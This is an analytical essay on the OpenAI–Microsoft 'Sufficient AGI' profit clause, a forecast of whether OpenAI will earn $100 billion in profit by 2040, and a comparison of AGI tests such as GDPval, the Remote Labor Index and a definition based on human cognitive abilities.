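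According to a later report by The Information, which The Decoder summarised in 2025, the contract called this standard "Sufficient AGI" and left OpenAI's board to decide whether the company's AI could generate the profits. The AI did not have to have earned them already. Microsoft had to approve the board's method. If the board found that the AI met the standard, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end.

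News outlets gave conflicting accounts of how much Microsoft stood to lose. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* cited a New York Times report that Microsoft would lose all access to OpenAI's technology. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing*, which relayed a Bloomberg report, said that Microsoft would lose rights only to new technology. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that a source had told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Some of these sources may have been describing access and others exclusivity, but the public reports do not make this clear.

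The $100 billion was the amount owed to investors if things went well, and nobody had presented it as an estimate of AGI's value. Most of it was owed to Microsoft. In court in May 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed a January 2023 memo that projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same figure. His testimony supports the size of the sum, but the wording about ability comes from The Information's reporting.

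A footnote to the memo showed the return growing by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling every four years. If the cap had grown at that rate through 2040, Microsoft's part alone would have reached about $1.7 trillion. The profit required for AGI would have grown more than eighteenfold without any change in what anyone meant by intelligence. If Microsoft had invested half as much on the same terms, the profit threshold would have been roughly half as large.

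### How the companies backed out of the clause

By mid-2025 the clause was delaying OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm, which needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Altman suggested that AGI was near, while Nadella dismissed such talk as hype. The two companies considered replacing AGI in the clause with "artificial superintelligence", a higher standard. Tom's Hardware reported that one person had told the Financial Times the clause was both "a negotiating chit" and a threat of "mutually assured destruction", because OpenAI stood to lose funding from the Japanese investor SoftBank without an agreement by the end of the year.

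Under a deal that OpenAI and Microsoft reached on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would then stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. But it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. A declaration would still be worth a great deal of money to OpenAI, but it could no longer leave Microsoft without the technology.

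GeekWire reported that the restructuring also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. This made it unclear how the 2023 wording, which referred to a "maximum" profit, still applied. The contract may have kept the old dollar figure or used some other definition. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but they did not give it (OpenAI, 2026).

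Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies had amended the agreement. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. The Information put that limit at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. A declaration of AGI would therefore no longer affect either the payments or the licence's exclusivity.

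Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called the new wording only an apparent reference to the clause. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so the conclusion is an inference, though a well-supported one. The announcement also does not cover Microsoft's right to the research methods, so the status of that right is unclear.

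### Ability to earn and actual earnings

The reported 2023 test was about what OpenAI's systems could earn for certain investors, but many news stories described it as a test of what OpenAI had earned. heise online, for instance, wrote that a model would count as AGI "as soon as it generates at least 100 billion dollars in profit". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* took the figure to mean annual profits, but said this was an assumption because the writer could not read the original article. Outlook Business referred to cumulative profits for investors. The Decoder's 2024 article presented the money as an addition to the Charter's test, requiring a system both to outperform people at most valuable work and to generate the returns.

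Windows Central wrote that OpenAI needed a system able to generate "up to $100 billion". Taken literally, this wording sets a maximum but no minimum, so a system able to generate any smaller amount would also qualify.

These differences could change the outcome of a forecast. Suppose an AI company becomes profitable in 2030 and earns $12 billion a year from then on, half of which belongs to its early investors.

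| Reading of the test | When the company passes |
|---|---|
| $100 billion of profit in a single year | Never |
| $100 billion of profit in total | 2038 |
| $100 billion of profit in total for early investors | 2046 |
| Ability to generate $100 billion for early investors | Possibly 2030, if the judges accept a long forecast |

By the end of 2040, the company has passed under two readings and failed under the other two.

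The reading closest to the reported wording is also the hardest to check. An auditor can add up last year's profits, but deciding whether a system could earn $100 billion means predicting its sales, prices, running costs and competitors. The published accounts of the clause also do not mention a time limit, and even a modest product could earn $100 billion if it sold for long enough. The board and Microsoft would have had to settle these questions in the method that Microsoft approved.

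### The case for using profit

Profits a company has already earned are much better evidence than a forecast. Training on similar puzzles may have inflated the early ARC scores, but it is harder to train a model this way for a test that depends on millions of customers continuing to pay. Customers will notice if the system is useless for their work, even if it does well in a laboratory.

Profits are also fairly easy to verify, because large companies publish audited accounts, but accounting rules leave some room for choice. If a company buys $60 billion of chips, spreading the cost over three years lowers its annual profit by $20 billion, while spreading it over six years lowers it by only $10 billion. The longer schedule makes the same business look $10 billion a year more profitable for the first three years. The difference disappears by the end of the sixth year, so a cumulative total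 is harder to inflate than a single year's profit.

The metric also helped the two companies by letting them agree on when certain rights would end without agreeing on the nature of intelligence. Under the 2019 wording, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI early and withheld from Microsoft the technology it had paid for. Willison points out that a contract depending on AGI needs something more concrete than the Charter's definition. A financial test met that need and protected Microsoft until its investment had at least a prospect of paying out in full.

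Thurrott thought the clause decidedly favoured Microsoft and asked why the companies did not simply tie the partnership to profits and leave AGI out of it. That objection seems right. The figure would have been just as useful in the contract if they had called it a "repayment threshold". The AGI label added only a connection to OpenAI's mission, and it led people outside the contract to mistake a commercial term for a scientific claim.

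### Profit without AGI

A company with 500 million subscribers paying $20 a month for its AI assistant would take in $120 billion a year. If its costs were $70 billion a year, it would make an annual profit of $50 billion and reach $100 billion in total profit after two years.

The assistant drafts letters, explains homework and fixes short pieces of code. But it can't learn the routines of a new office over its first month, or run a project from start to finish. Few people would call it AGI, since it lacks abilities that an ordinary employee has. Its owner is rich because it is moderately useful to very many people.

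If the company then raises the price by $5 a month and nobody cancels, its annual profit grows by $30 billion, even though the assistant is no more capable than before. A higher profit may show only that customers have no good alternative.

An assistant this limited could keep its 500 million paying customers for the two years the company needs because of habit, a famous brand or a deal to install it on every new phone. A defender of the metric could object that a better assistant would soon replace it, and that may be true in a competitive market.

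### AGI without profit

Suppose five companies build AGI in the same year, and their systems can do any office task a person can. A task that used to cost $50 in wages costs $1 in computing, and customers order 100 billion such tasks a year.

Any company that charges $40 a task will lose its customers to one that charges $30, and competition keeps pushing the price down until it reaches $1.05. Customers save $48.95 on every task, or about $4.9 trillion a year. The five companies together make 5 cents a task, or $5 billion a year. If they share the market equally, each earns $1 billion a year and needs a century to earn a total of $100 billion. By a test of earned profits, none of them has AGI in 2040, even though machines are doing most office work.

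This could also happen if a government banned the sale of AGI, or if a developer used it for research and never sold it. In a 2023 story that Willison quotes, the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI paying investors their capped return and then using superintelligence to give everyone abundance, so that nobody needed Microsoft's products any more. heise online raised the possibility that Microsoft might one day sell something equivalent to AGI that, for financial reasons, the companies could not yet call AGI.

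Under the reported 2023 wording, the five companies might still pass, because the test was whether their systems had the ability to make the money. If one of them had no rivals and charged $40 for each of the 100 billion tasks, it would make $3.9 trillion a year. So the result depends on whether the judges assume the company has competitors. The clause left OpenAI's board to judge this by a method Microsoft had approved, so the two parties with the most at stake would have chosen the assumption.

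Nadella proposed a different economic test in 2025, when he argued that the real sign of AGI would be growth of 10% a year in the world economy. This test counts gains made by customers and rival firms, which a single company's profit leaves out. But it would miss an AGI that one laboratory kept to itself, and the growth could come years after AGI if businesses were slow to adopt the technology.

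### Would an expert panel have solved the problem?

The panel of October 2025 was an improvement in one respect, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and its board could no longer make that decision alone. Sensible experts would also have been more accurate than a profit threshold in both examples above. They could have ruled that the subscription assistant was not AGI because of its failures, and recognised the five companies' systems as AGI despite their thin profits.

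But experts still need to know what they are judging. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Suppose a panel of five has to judge a system that does most office work but needs a great deal of training to learn anything new. Two members vote no because it learns inefficiently, and two vote yes because it can do paid work. The verdict then depends on who chose the fifth member, so the argument about definitions moves from OpenAI's boardroom to the selection of the panel.

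OpenAI's leaders offered little guidance on how to define AGI. In August 2025, Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. He and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, preferred to aim for an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means" when the time came.

The trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave little indication of how a court would treat a disputed declaration of AGI. The central question was whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, which is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, but The Information reported that the trial mostly avoided direct discussion of what AGI is. The judge told the jury that it was not a technical case and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

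The panel was also a weak basis for any forecast about 2040, because it could verify AGI only if OpenAI first declared it. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI had a strong reason to declare AGI while it was sharing revenue and Microsoft had exclusive rights, but the April 2026 terms removed that reason. A forecast that "the panel will verify AGI by 2040" would resolve no if OpenAI built AGI in 2035 but never asked the panel to confirm it.

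## Will OpenAI earn $100 billion in profit by 2040?

OpenAI probably won't earn $100 billion in profit by 2040; the calculation below gives a probability of about 30%. Earning that much would not show that OpenAI had built AGI, but it makes a good forecasting question because an auditor can check the answer.

The event has two versions. In the annual version, OpenAI reports audited net income (profit after all costs, interest and tax) of at least $100 billion for one financial year ending by 31 December 2040. In the cumulative version, its total profits minus its total losses since its founding in 2015 reach $100 billion by that date. Both versions count only profit that belongs to OpenAI's own shareholders, with no adjustment for inflation. If another company absorbs OpenAI and stops publishing separate accounts for it, any version that OpenAI has not yet met resolves no. The final answer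 may not be known until early 2041, when the accounts for 2040 will come out.

### What OpenAI earns and loses now

OpenAI's accounts are not yet public, because it is a private company. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and now plans to list in 2027. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from leaked audited accounts that he says the Financial Times verified. For the third quarter of 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays press reports on a presentation to investors. The forecasts come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, and from CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), which covers a company presentation from July.

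| Period | Revenue | Loss or cash burn | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | Operating loss $8.8 billion, net loss $5.1 billion | Audited, leaked |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | Operating loss $20.9 billion, net loss $38.5 billion | Audited, leaked |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Operating loss $10.9 billion | Investor presentation and an unnamed source |
| 2026, expected | $35 billion | Cash burn $45 billion | Unnamed sources |
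| 2027, forecast | $105 billion | Cash burn $40 billion | Unnamed sources |
| 2026–2030, forecast | $840 billion in total, $350 billion in 2030 | Cash burn $278 billion in total | Company presentation seen by the Financial Times |

Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than its business brings in. The revenue and cash flow forecasts in the July presentation do not translate directly into net income, but they make a large profit before 2031 look unlikely.

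OpenAI's net loss for 2025 overstates how badly the business did, because it includes a $41.6 billion charge for the rising value of financial instruments that investors could convert into shares. Accounting rules count that rise as a loss for the company. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, puts the loss without this charge at closer to $8 billion, but that seems too low for a company that lost $20.9 billion on its operations. Under the same rules, a company whose value collapsed could report a large profit. The rules should matter less after a company goes public, when such instruments usually become ordinary shares.

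The third-quarter operating loss may be too low because it leaves out employees' pay in shares. Dina reports, citing the Financial Times, that the loss was about $13.5 billion with that pay included. Audited net income counts pay in shares as a cost, so $13.5 billion is the better guide.

### The missing $20 billion

In late September 2026, several news outlets put OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at about $70 billion. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors the figure was close to $50 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* explains that OpenAI's investors had produced the higher number while trying to compare the company with its rival Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar,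 later confirmed on the record that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September.

OpenAI's revenue run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, and the sources largely blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. In October, OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion or more by year-end, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Inc. Russia (2026). Reaching $70 billion would require the run rate to grow by 40% in December.

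The slowdown also makes the forecast for 2027 look ambitious. If OpenAI starts the year at a run rate of $50 billion and grows by the same percentage each month, it has to end the year at a run rate of about $190 billion to bring in $105 billion in revenue. That requires growth of nearly 12% a month, after two months in which it hardly grew.

Two flat months are weak evidence about 2040. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that leaked run rates are often calculated with non-standard methods, and OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its own. Booked revenue is still on course to be about 2.7 times the 2025 figure.

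### Companies that have earned $100 billion

At least five companies have reported a profit of $100 billion or more in a single year. The last column shows how long each took to reach that profit after its annual revenue was close to the $35 billion expected for OpenAI in 2026.

| Company and financial year | Net income | Revenue | Net margin | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2018 | $111 billion | $356 billion | 31% | Not comparable (state oil company) |
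| Alphabet, 2024 | $100 billion | $350 billion | 29% | 13 years |
| Microsoft, 2025 | $102 billion | $282 billion | 36% | 21 years |
| Apple, 2025 | $112 billion | $416 billion | 27% | About 17 years |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | $120 billion | $216 billion | 56% | About 3 years |

OpenAI has 14 years to reach $100 billion in profit. Given the same time, Alphabet would have succeeded with a year to spare, while Apple and Microsoft would have missed the deadline. NVIDIA's growth shows that a boom can make the wait much shorter, but NVIDIA made its money by selling chips to companies like OpenAI, for which chips are an expense.

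All five companies made at least 27 cents of profit on every dollar of revenue. High revenue without a high margin has not been enough to reach $100 billion in profit. Walmart took in $681 billion in its 2025 financial year and earned $19 billion.

These examples are also all successes. Hundreds of companies have had revenue of $35 billion or more, and very few came near $100 billion in profit, so the base rate is only a percent or two. The estimate for OpenAI should be much higher because hardly any company of its size has grown so fast, but the base rate is a good reason to be wary of treating Alphabet's history as typical.

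### How much revenue would it take?

To earn $100 billion in profit in a single year, OpenAI would need revenue of $100 billion divided by its net margin. The growth rates below cover the 14 years from 2026 to 2040.

| Net margin | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from $35 billion of booked revenue | Yearly growth from a $50 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 billion | 34% | 30% |
| 10% | $1,000 billion | 27% | 24% |
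| 20% | $500 billion | 21% | 18% |
| 30% | $333 billion | 17% | 15% |

At a 20% margin, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 18% a year to produce $100 billion in profit by 2040, compared with 15% if the mistaken run rate of $70 billion had been correct. The $20 billion error, which alarmed investors in October, therefore matters less for 2040 than whether OpenAI's eventual margin is 10% or 20%.

OpenAI forecasts revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which would match Alphabet's in 2024. At that level, a profit margin of 29% would earn it $100 billion a year without any further growth. If its 2030 revenue is only half the forecast, it could still reach $500 billion in 2040 by growing 11% a year.

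The margin is a harder problem. In 2025 the direct cost of serving customers, which includes running the models, took 57 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from 72 cents in 2024. That left 43 cents. A company paying tax at the 21% US federal rate needs about 25 cents of pre-tax profit on each dollar to keep 20 cents after tax, so OpenAI would have about 17 cents left for research, marketing and administration. In 2025 it spent $2.03 on those three things for every dollar of revenue.

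Growth could close much of that gap. On revenue of $500 billion, 17 cents per dollar comes to about $86 billion, a little over three times what OpenAI spent on those three items in 2025. Revenue would have grown 38-fold. OpenAI could therefore afford much more research than it does now, but its research budget would have to grow far more slowly than its sales. The company may not want to accept that limit if it believes its next model will be worth trillions of dollars.

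### Why the cumulative version is not simply easier

A total built up over many years sounds less demanding than $100 billion in one year, but OpenAI has to earn back its losses first. Its audited net losses for 2024 and 2025 add up to $43.6 billion. (That is the shareholders' part. Counting the losses assigned to other owners within the group, the total is $69.2 billion.)

If OpenAI lost another $2 billion before 2024, and its net losses from 2026 to 2030 equal the $278 billion of cash it expects to burn, it would start 2031 about $324 billion down. It would then need to earn $424 billion over the next ten years to reach $100 billion in total profit. Cash burn is only a rough guide to net losses, since accounts spread the cost of chips and data centres over several years.

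At a net margin of 20%, that would require average revenue of $212 billion a year in the 2030s, well below the company's forecast for 2030 alone. At 10% it would require $424 billion a year, and at 5%, $848 billion.

OpenAI could meet either version and miss the other, because the cumulative version also depends on how early it becomes profitable. If its profit rose by the same amount every year from zero in 2030, it would meet the cumulative version with a profit of $77 billion in 2040, without ever earning $100 billion in a year. If it broke even through 2035 and its annual profit then grew by $20 billion each year, it would earn $100 billion in 2040 but $300 billion over the decade, which would not cover the earlier losses.

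### What could go wrong even if the technology works

The most obvious danger is price competition. Suppose OpenAI has $500 billion in revenue and $375 billion in costs, leaving a pre-tax profit of $125 billion. If a rival then forces it to cut prices by 20% and it sells no more than before, revenue falls to $400 billion and pre-tax profit falls by 80%, to $25 billion.

OpenAI has already cut prices substantially to win customers from Anthropic and compete with cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download, according to reporter.gr's *OpenAI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. In October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range, according to PYMNTS. Lower prices may attract enough new business to offset the cuts, and cheaper computing may protect the margin, but customers who can easily switch suppliers will probably keep much of the gain.

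Computing costs could also grow faster than sales. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July the figure had risen to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Much of this spending is hard to cancel because the company has signed commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade. If revenue to 2030 came in 10% below plan and spending did not change, OpenAI would burn $362 billion instead of $278 billion.

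OpenAI could run out of cash before the profits arrive, even if its product is excellent. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, but the July plan showed that by 2028 it would use up the $122 billion it raised in March. Dina reports that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in December and that borrowing is expensive for it because the major credit agencies don't rate it. If the cash ran out, creditors might break the company up, or a richer company might buy it. The forecast would then probably resolve no, even if the business later made large profits for its new owner.

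Regulators could restrict what OpenAI sells or delay its models. Altman has already cited safety concerns as his reason for not listing the company in 2026, according to CNA. OpenAI might also choose to stay unprofitable by spending whatever it earns on the next generation of models.

Inflation makes the target easier to reach. At 2.5% a year, $100 billion in 2040 would be worth about $71 billion in 2026 dollars, and at 5% only about $50 billion. A threshold set in 2026 dollars would be a better test of real economic success.

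### What OpenAI's share price implies

The price investors pay for OpenAI implies a rough forecast of its profits. Its latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion. If investors want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends, the company has to be worth about $4.7 trillion in 2040. A valuation of 25 to 30 times yearly earnings is fairly typical for a large technology company, and would require yearly profits of roughly $160 billion to $190 billion. Issuing new shares before then would raise the required profit.

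Investors could pay $1.25 trillion for OpenAI while putting the probability of $100 billion in profit well below 50%, because a price reflects the average over all outcomes. They would pay the same for a one-in-four chance of a company worth $19 trillion in 2040 and a three-in-four chance of nothing. The price still shows that people with money at stake take profits on this scale seriously. It may also be too high. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improves quickly.

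### A probability for each version

The percentages here are the author's estimates. They start with a 75% chance that OpenAI, or a clear successor, publishes its own audited accounts for long enough to settle the question. The table then divides the possibilities according to the highest yearly revenue the company reaches by 2040.

| Highest yearly revenue | Chance | Chance of then meeting the annual version | Chance of then meeting the cumulative version |
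|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion or more | 20% | 85% | 80% |
| $500 billion to $1 trillion | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| $250 billion to $500 billion | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Below $250 billion | 25% | 0% | 5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives 40% for the annual version and 43% for the cumulative one. Multiplying these by the 75% chance of usable accounts gives 30% and 32%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

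The table gives OpenAI an even chance of reaching $500 billion in revenue. To get there, its revenue would have to grow about 18% a year from the present run rate, close to Alphabet's growth rate on its way to $100 billion in profit. Few companies grow that fast for so long, but OpenAI could do it even if its growth slowed drastically from its recent pace. OpenAI is less likely to earn a sufficient margin than the record of the five successful companies suggests, because it has strong competitors and has never come close to a profit.

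The forecast depends most on the net margin. If the margin were certain to be 10%, OpenAI would need $1 trillion in revenue, and the chance of meeting the annual version would fall to 15%. At 20% the chance would be 38%, and at 30%, close to what Alphabet and Apple earn, it would be about 50%. Lowering the chance of reaching $500 billion in revenue from 50% to 30% cuts the forecast to about 21%, and raising it to 70% gives about 39%. Varying the chance of usable accounts from 60% to 90% moves the forecast only from 24% to 36%. A reasonable range for either version is therefore 15% to 50%, and someone who disagrees with the central figure most likely disagrees about how much profit competition will leave for companies that sell AI.

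### Anthropic is closer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost more than a dollar per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales exaggerates its lead in revenue but cannot explain a difference in losses of more than $10 billion.

Anthropic also went public in November, so its accounts are public, and they show why forecasters need to specify which measure of profit they mean. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Khaama Press' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) attributes about $72.4 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss was $693 million.

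At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, and its revenue would have to grow about 15% a year to reach $500 billion in 2040. It faces the same price competition as OpenAI and has made large commitments to buy computing. Using the same method, the author estimates that Anthropic has perhaps a 40% chance of earning $100 billion in profit in a single year by 2040. A looser forecast, that "a company building advanced AI" will earn that much in a year by 2040, came true in 2024, when Alphabet did so mostly by selling advertisements.

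## Do tests of paid work or of human mental abilities define AGI better?

Tests of human mental abilities come closer than tests of paid work to what most people mean by AGI, because they cover memory and learning as well as finished products. Tests of paid work are easier to judge, since an experienced professional can compare two spreadsheets and say which is better. Both avoid the main fault of a profit figure, which can rise just because a company has no competitors. But two people with the same ability scores in front of them can disagree about whether a system is AGI, because one uses the average and the other uses the lowest score.

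### GDPval and office work

OpenAI built *GDPval* to measure how well AI does ordinary professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mostly computer-based occupations that earn the most in total wages in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a client.

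Judges who work in the same occupation see the request and at least two unlabelled pieces of work, then rank the pieces. A model's score is the share of comparisons with a human professional's work that it wins or ties, on a public subset of 220 tasks.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of three work tests for the research institute Epoch AI. That score combines 60% wins and 14% ties, so the judges preferred the model's work more than twice as often as the professional's.

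Human level on this scale is a little over 50%, because two equally good professionals would win equally often and sometimes tie. By that standard AI has already overtaken the experts, but the tasks are much more clearly defined than a job. Each request contains everything the worker needs to know, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. When Patwardhan's team gave models less context, the models' work got worse.

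OpenAI could still run GDPval in 2040, but its tasks are already going out of date. More than half depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that two of the public tasks relied on pages that no longer worked. About 5% treat a past period as the future. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

The human comparison may also disappear. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that stronger models could replace the professionals as the baseline, so that the test has no upper limit. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own version of GDPval, made a similar change in September 2026 by anchoring its scale to an AI model instead of a human professional. Scores on such a scale can show which of two models is better, but testing a forecast about human-level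 work requires a comparison with the original human deliverables.

### The Remote Labor Index

AI does much worse on a second test of paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real projects they bought from freelancers, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. They started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and removed those that need physical labour, contact with the client or teamwork, along with others that are hard to judge on a screen. The final 240 projects include animations, architectural drawings, product designs and music. The projects took people 29 hours on average and cost about $144,000 in total.

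Three human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as being at least as good. The evaluators agree with one another about 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The jobs it completed successfully were mostly cheap and worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the company Scale AI, reports higher rates in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 has the highest, at 15.8%, or about 38 projects, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 is at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is at 6.3%.

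Some of the rise came from giving the later systems more time and better tools. The early systems had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed, according to Brand and Burnham. The later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved one. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is therefore a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved, although a client would care only about the result.

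The index could still work in 2040. The evaluators keep 230 projects private, so developers can't easily train on them, and the freelancers' files provide a fixed standard. Someone would have to preserve those files and the software that opens them, and keep paying people to judge the AI's work. An AI judge can't yet replace them adequately. The one the centre tried gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human judges gave. Checking a 3D model properly requires operating 3D software, which the AI judge, like the AI worker, does badly.

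A perfect score on the index wouldn't prove that an AI is AGI. Mazeika's team points out that calculators automated the job of human calculators but could do none of the jobs those people moved to. They argue that an AI that could automate all current remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. That seems reasonable, but the index covers only 23 categories of work, and by 2040 freelancers may be doing jobs that didn't exist when the researchers bought these projects.

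### Why scores on "work" differ so much

In February 2026, the best AI scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap probably has more to do with the kind of work than with its length. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index mostly involve pictures, sound and 3D models, which current systems handle less well. The freelance projects also take people about four times as long, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on the longer projects in its index than on the shorter ones.

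An AI's result also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a tax return has 20 requirements, and an AI meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the judges award partial credit, its average score is 95%. If they accept only a flawless return, it passes 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Tax clients would rightly care more about the second figure.

Tests that included GPT-6 Astra show how much the score can vary. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks and reports both a pass rate and a score that apparently gives partial credit. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) uses tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* uses 50 tax assignments and passes an attempt only if it earns at least 95% of the available marks.

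| Test | What the percentage counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Average score on the tasks | 73.1% |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Average share of the marking scheme met | 65% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks passed | 42.6% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Attempts that earn at least 95% of the marks | 4.8% |

The two figures for Agents' Last Exam come from the same model on the same tasks, so a forecast that AI will "score 70% on professional work" could already be true or a long way off, depending on which figure is used. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores high on tests like these to be a useful assistant but not to replace whole jobs, because people would still have to decide what needs doing and check the results.

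### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft, suggested a test in 2023 that leaves much more of the planning to the machine. An AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within a few months by selling products online. It has to find something people want, arrange for a manufacturer to make it, negotiate prices and run the advertising, with very little human help.

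The AI chooses its own tasks, so nobody has to select a representative set, and its bank balance in effect determines whether it passes. Suleyman did not set up an official contest, so the test has no launch result or leaderboard to compare with the other two. He also described the ability that passing would show as "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI.

The test's main weakness is that an AI can pass by luck. An AI that stakes its entire $100,000 on a fair bet at nine to one has a 10% chance of finishing with $1 million. If a company runs 50 copies that each make a separate bet, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one succeeds, and the company can announce only that result. The 50 attempts would cost $5 million. Requiring the AI to sell goods rules out such bets, but it could still gamble on a fashionable product. A fair version of the test would limit the number of attempts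 and publish the result of each one.

Anyone with the money could run this test in 2040. Inflation over a few months would hardly affect a tenfold gain, so it will distort this target less than OpenAI's $100 billion one. But online shops may face much more competition by then. If thousands of equally capable AIs are selling the same phone cases, perhaps none of them will make much money, and a system that could have passed in 2030 would fail in 2040 with the same abilities.

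### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* uses human mental abilities as its standard instead of paid work. It relies on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, which suggests that both draw on a shared ability. The theory groups such narrow skills into broad abilities, with general intelligence at the top.

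One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which builds on the same framework, notes that the AGI definition drops six physical or sensory abilities and forms ten areas from the rest. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
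| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a conversation was about yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, or avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
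| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

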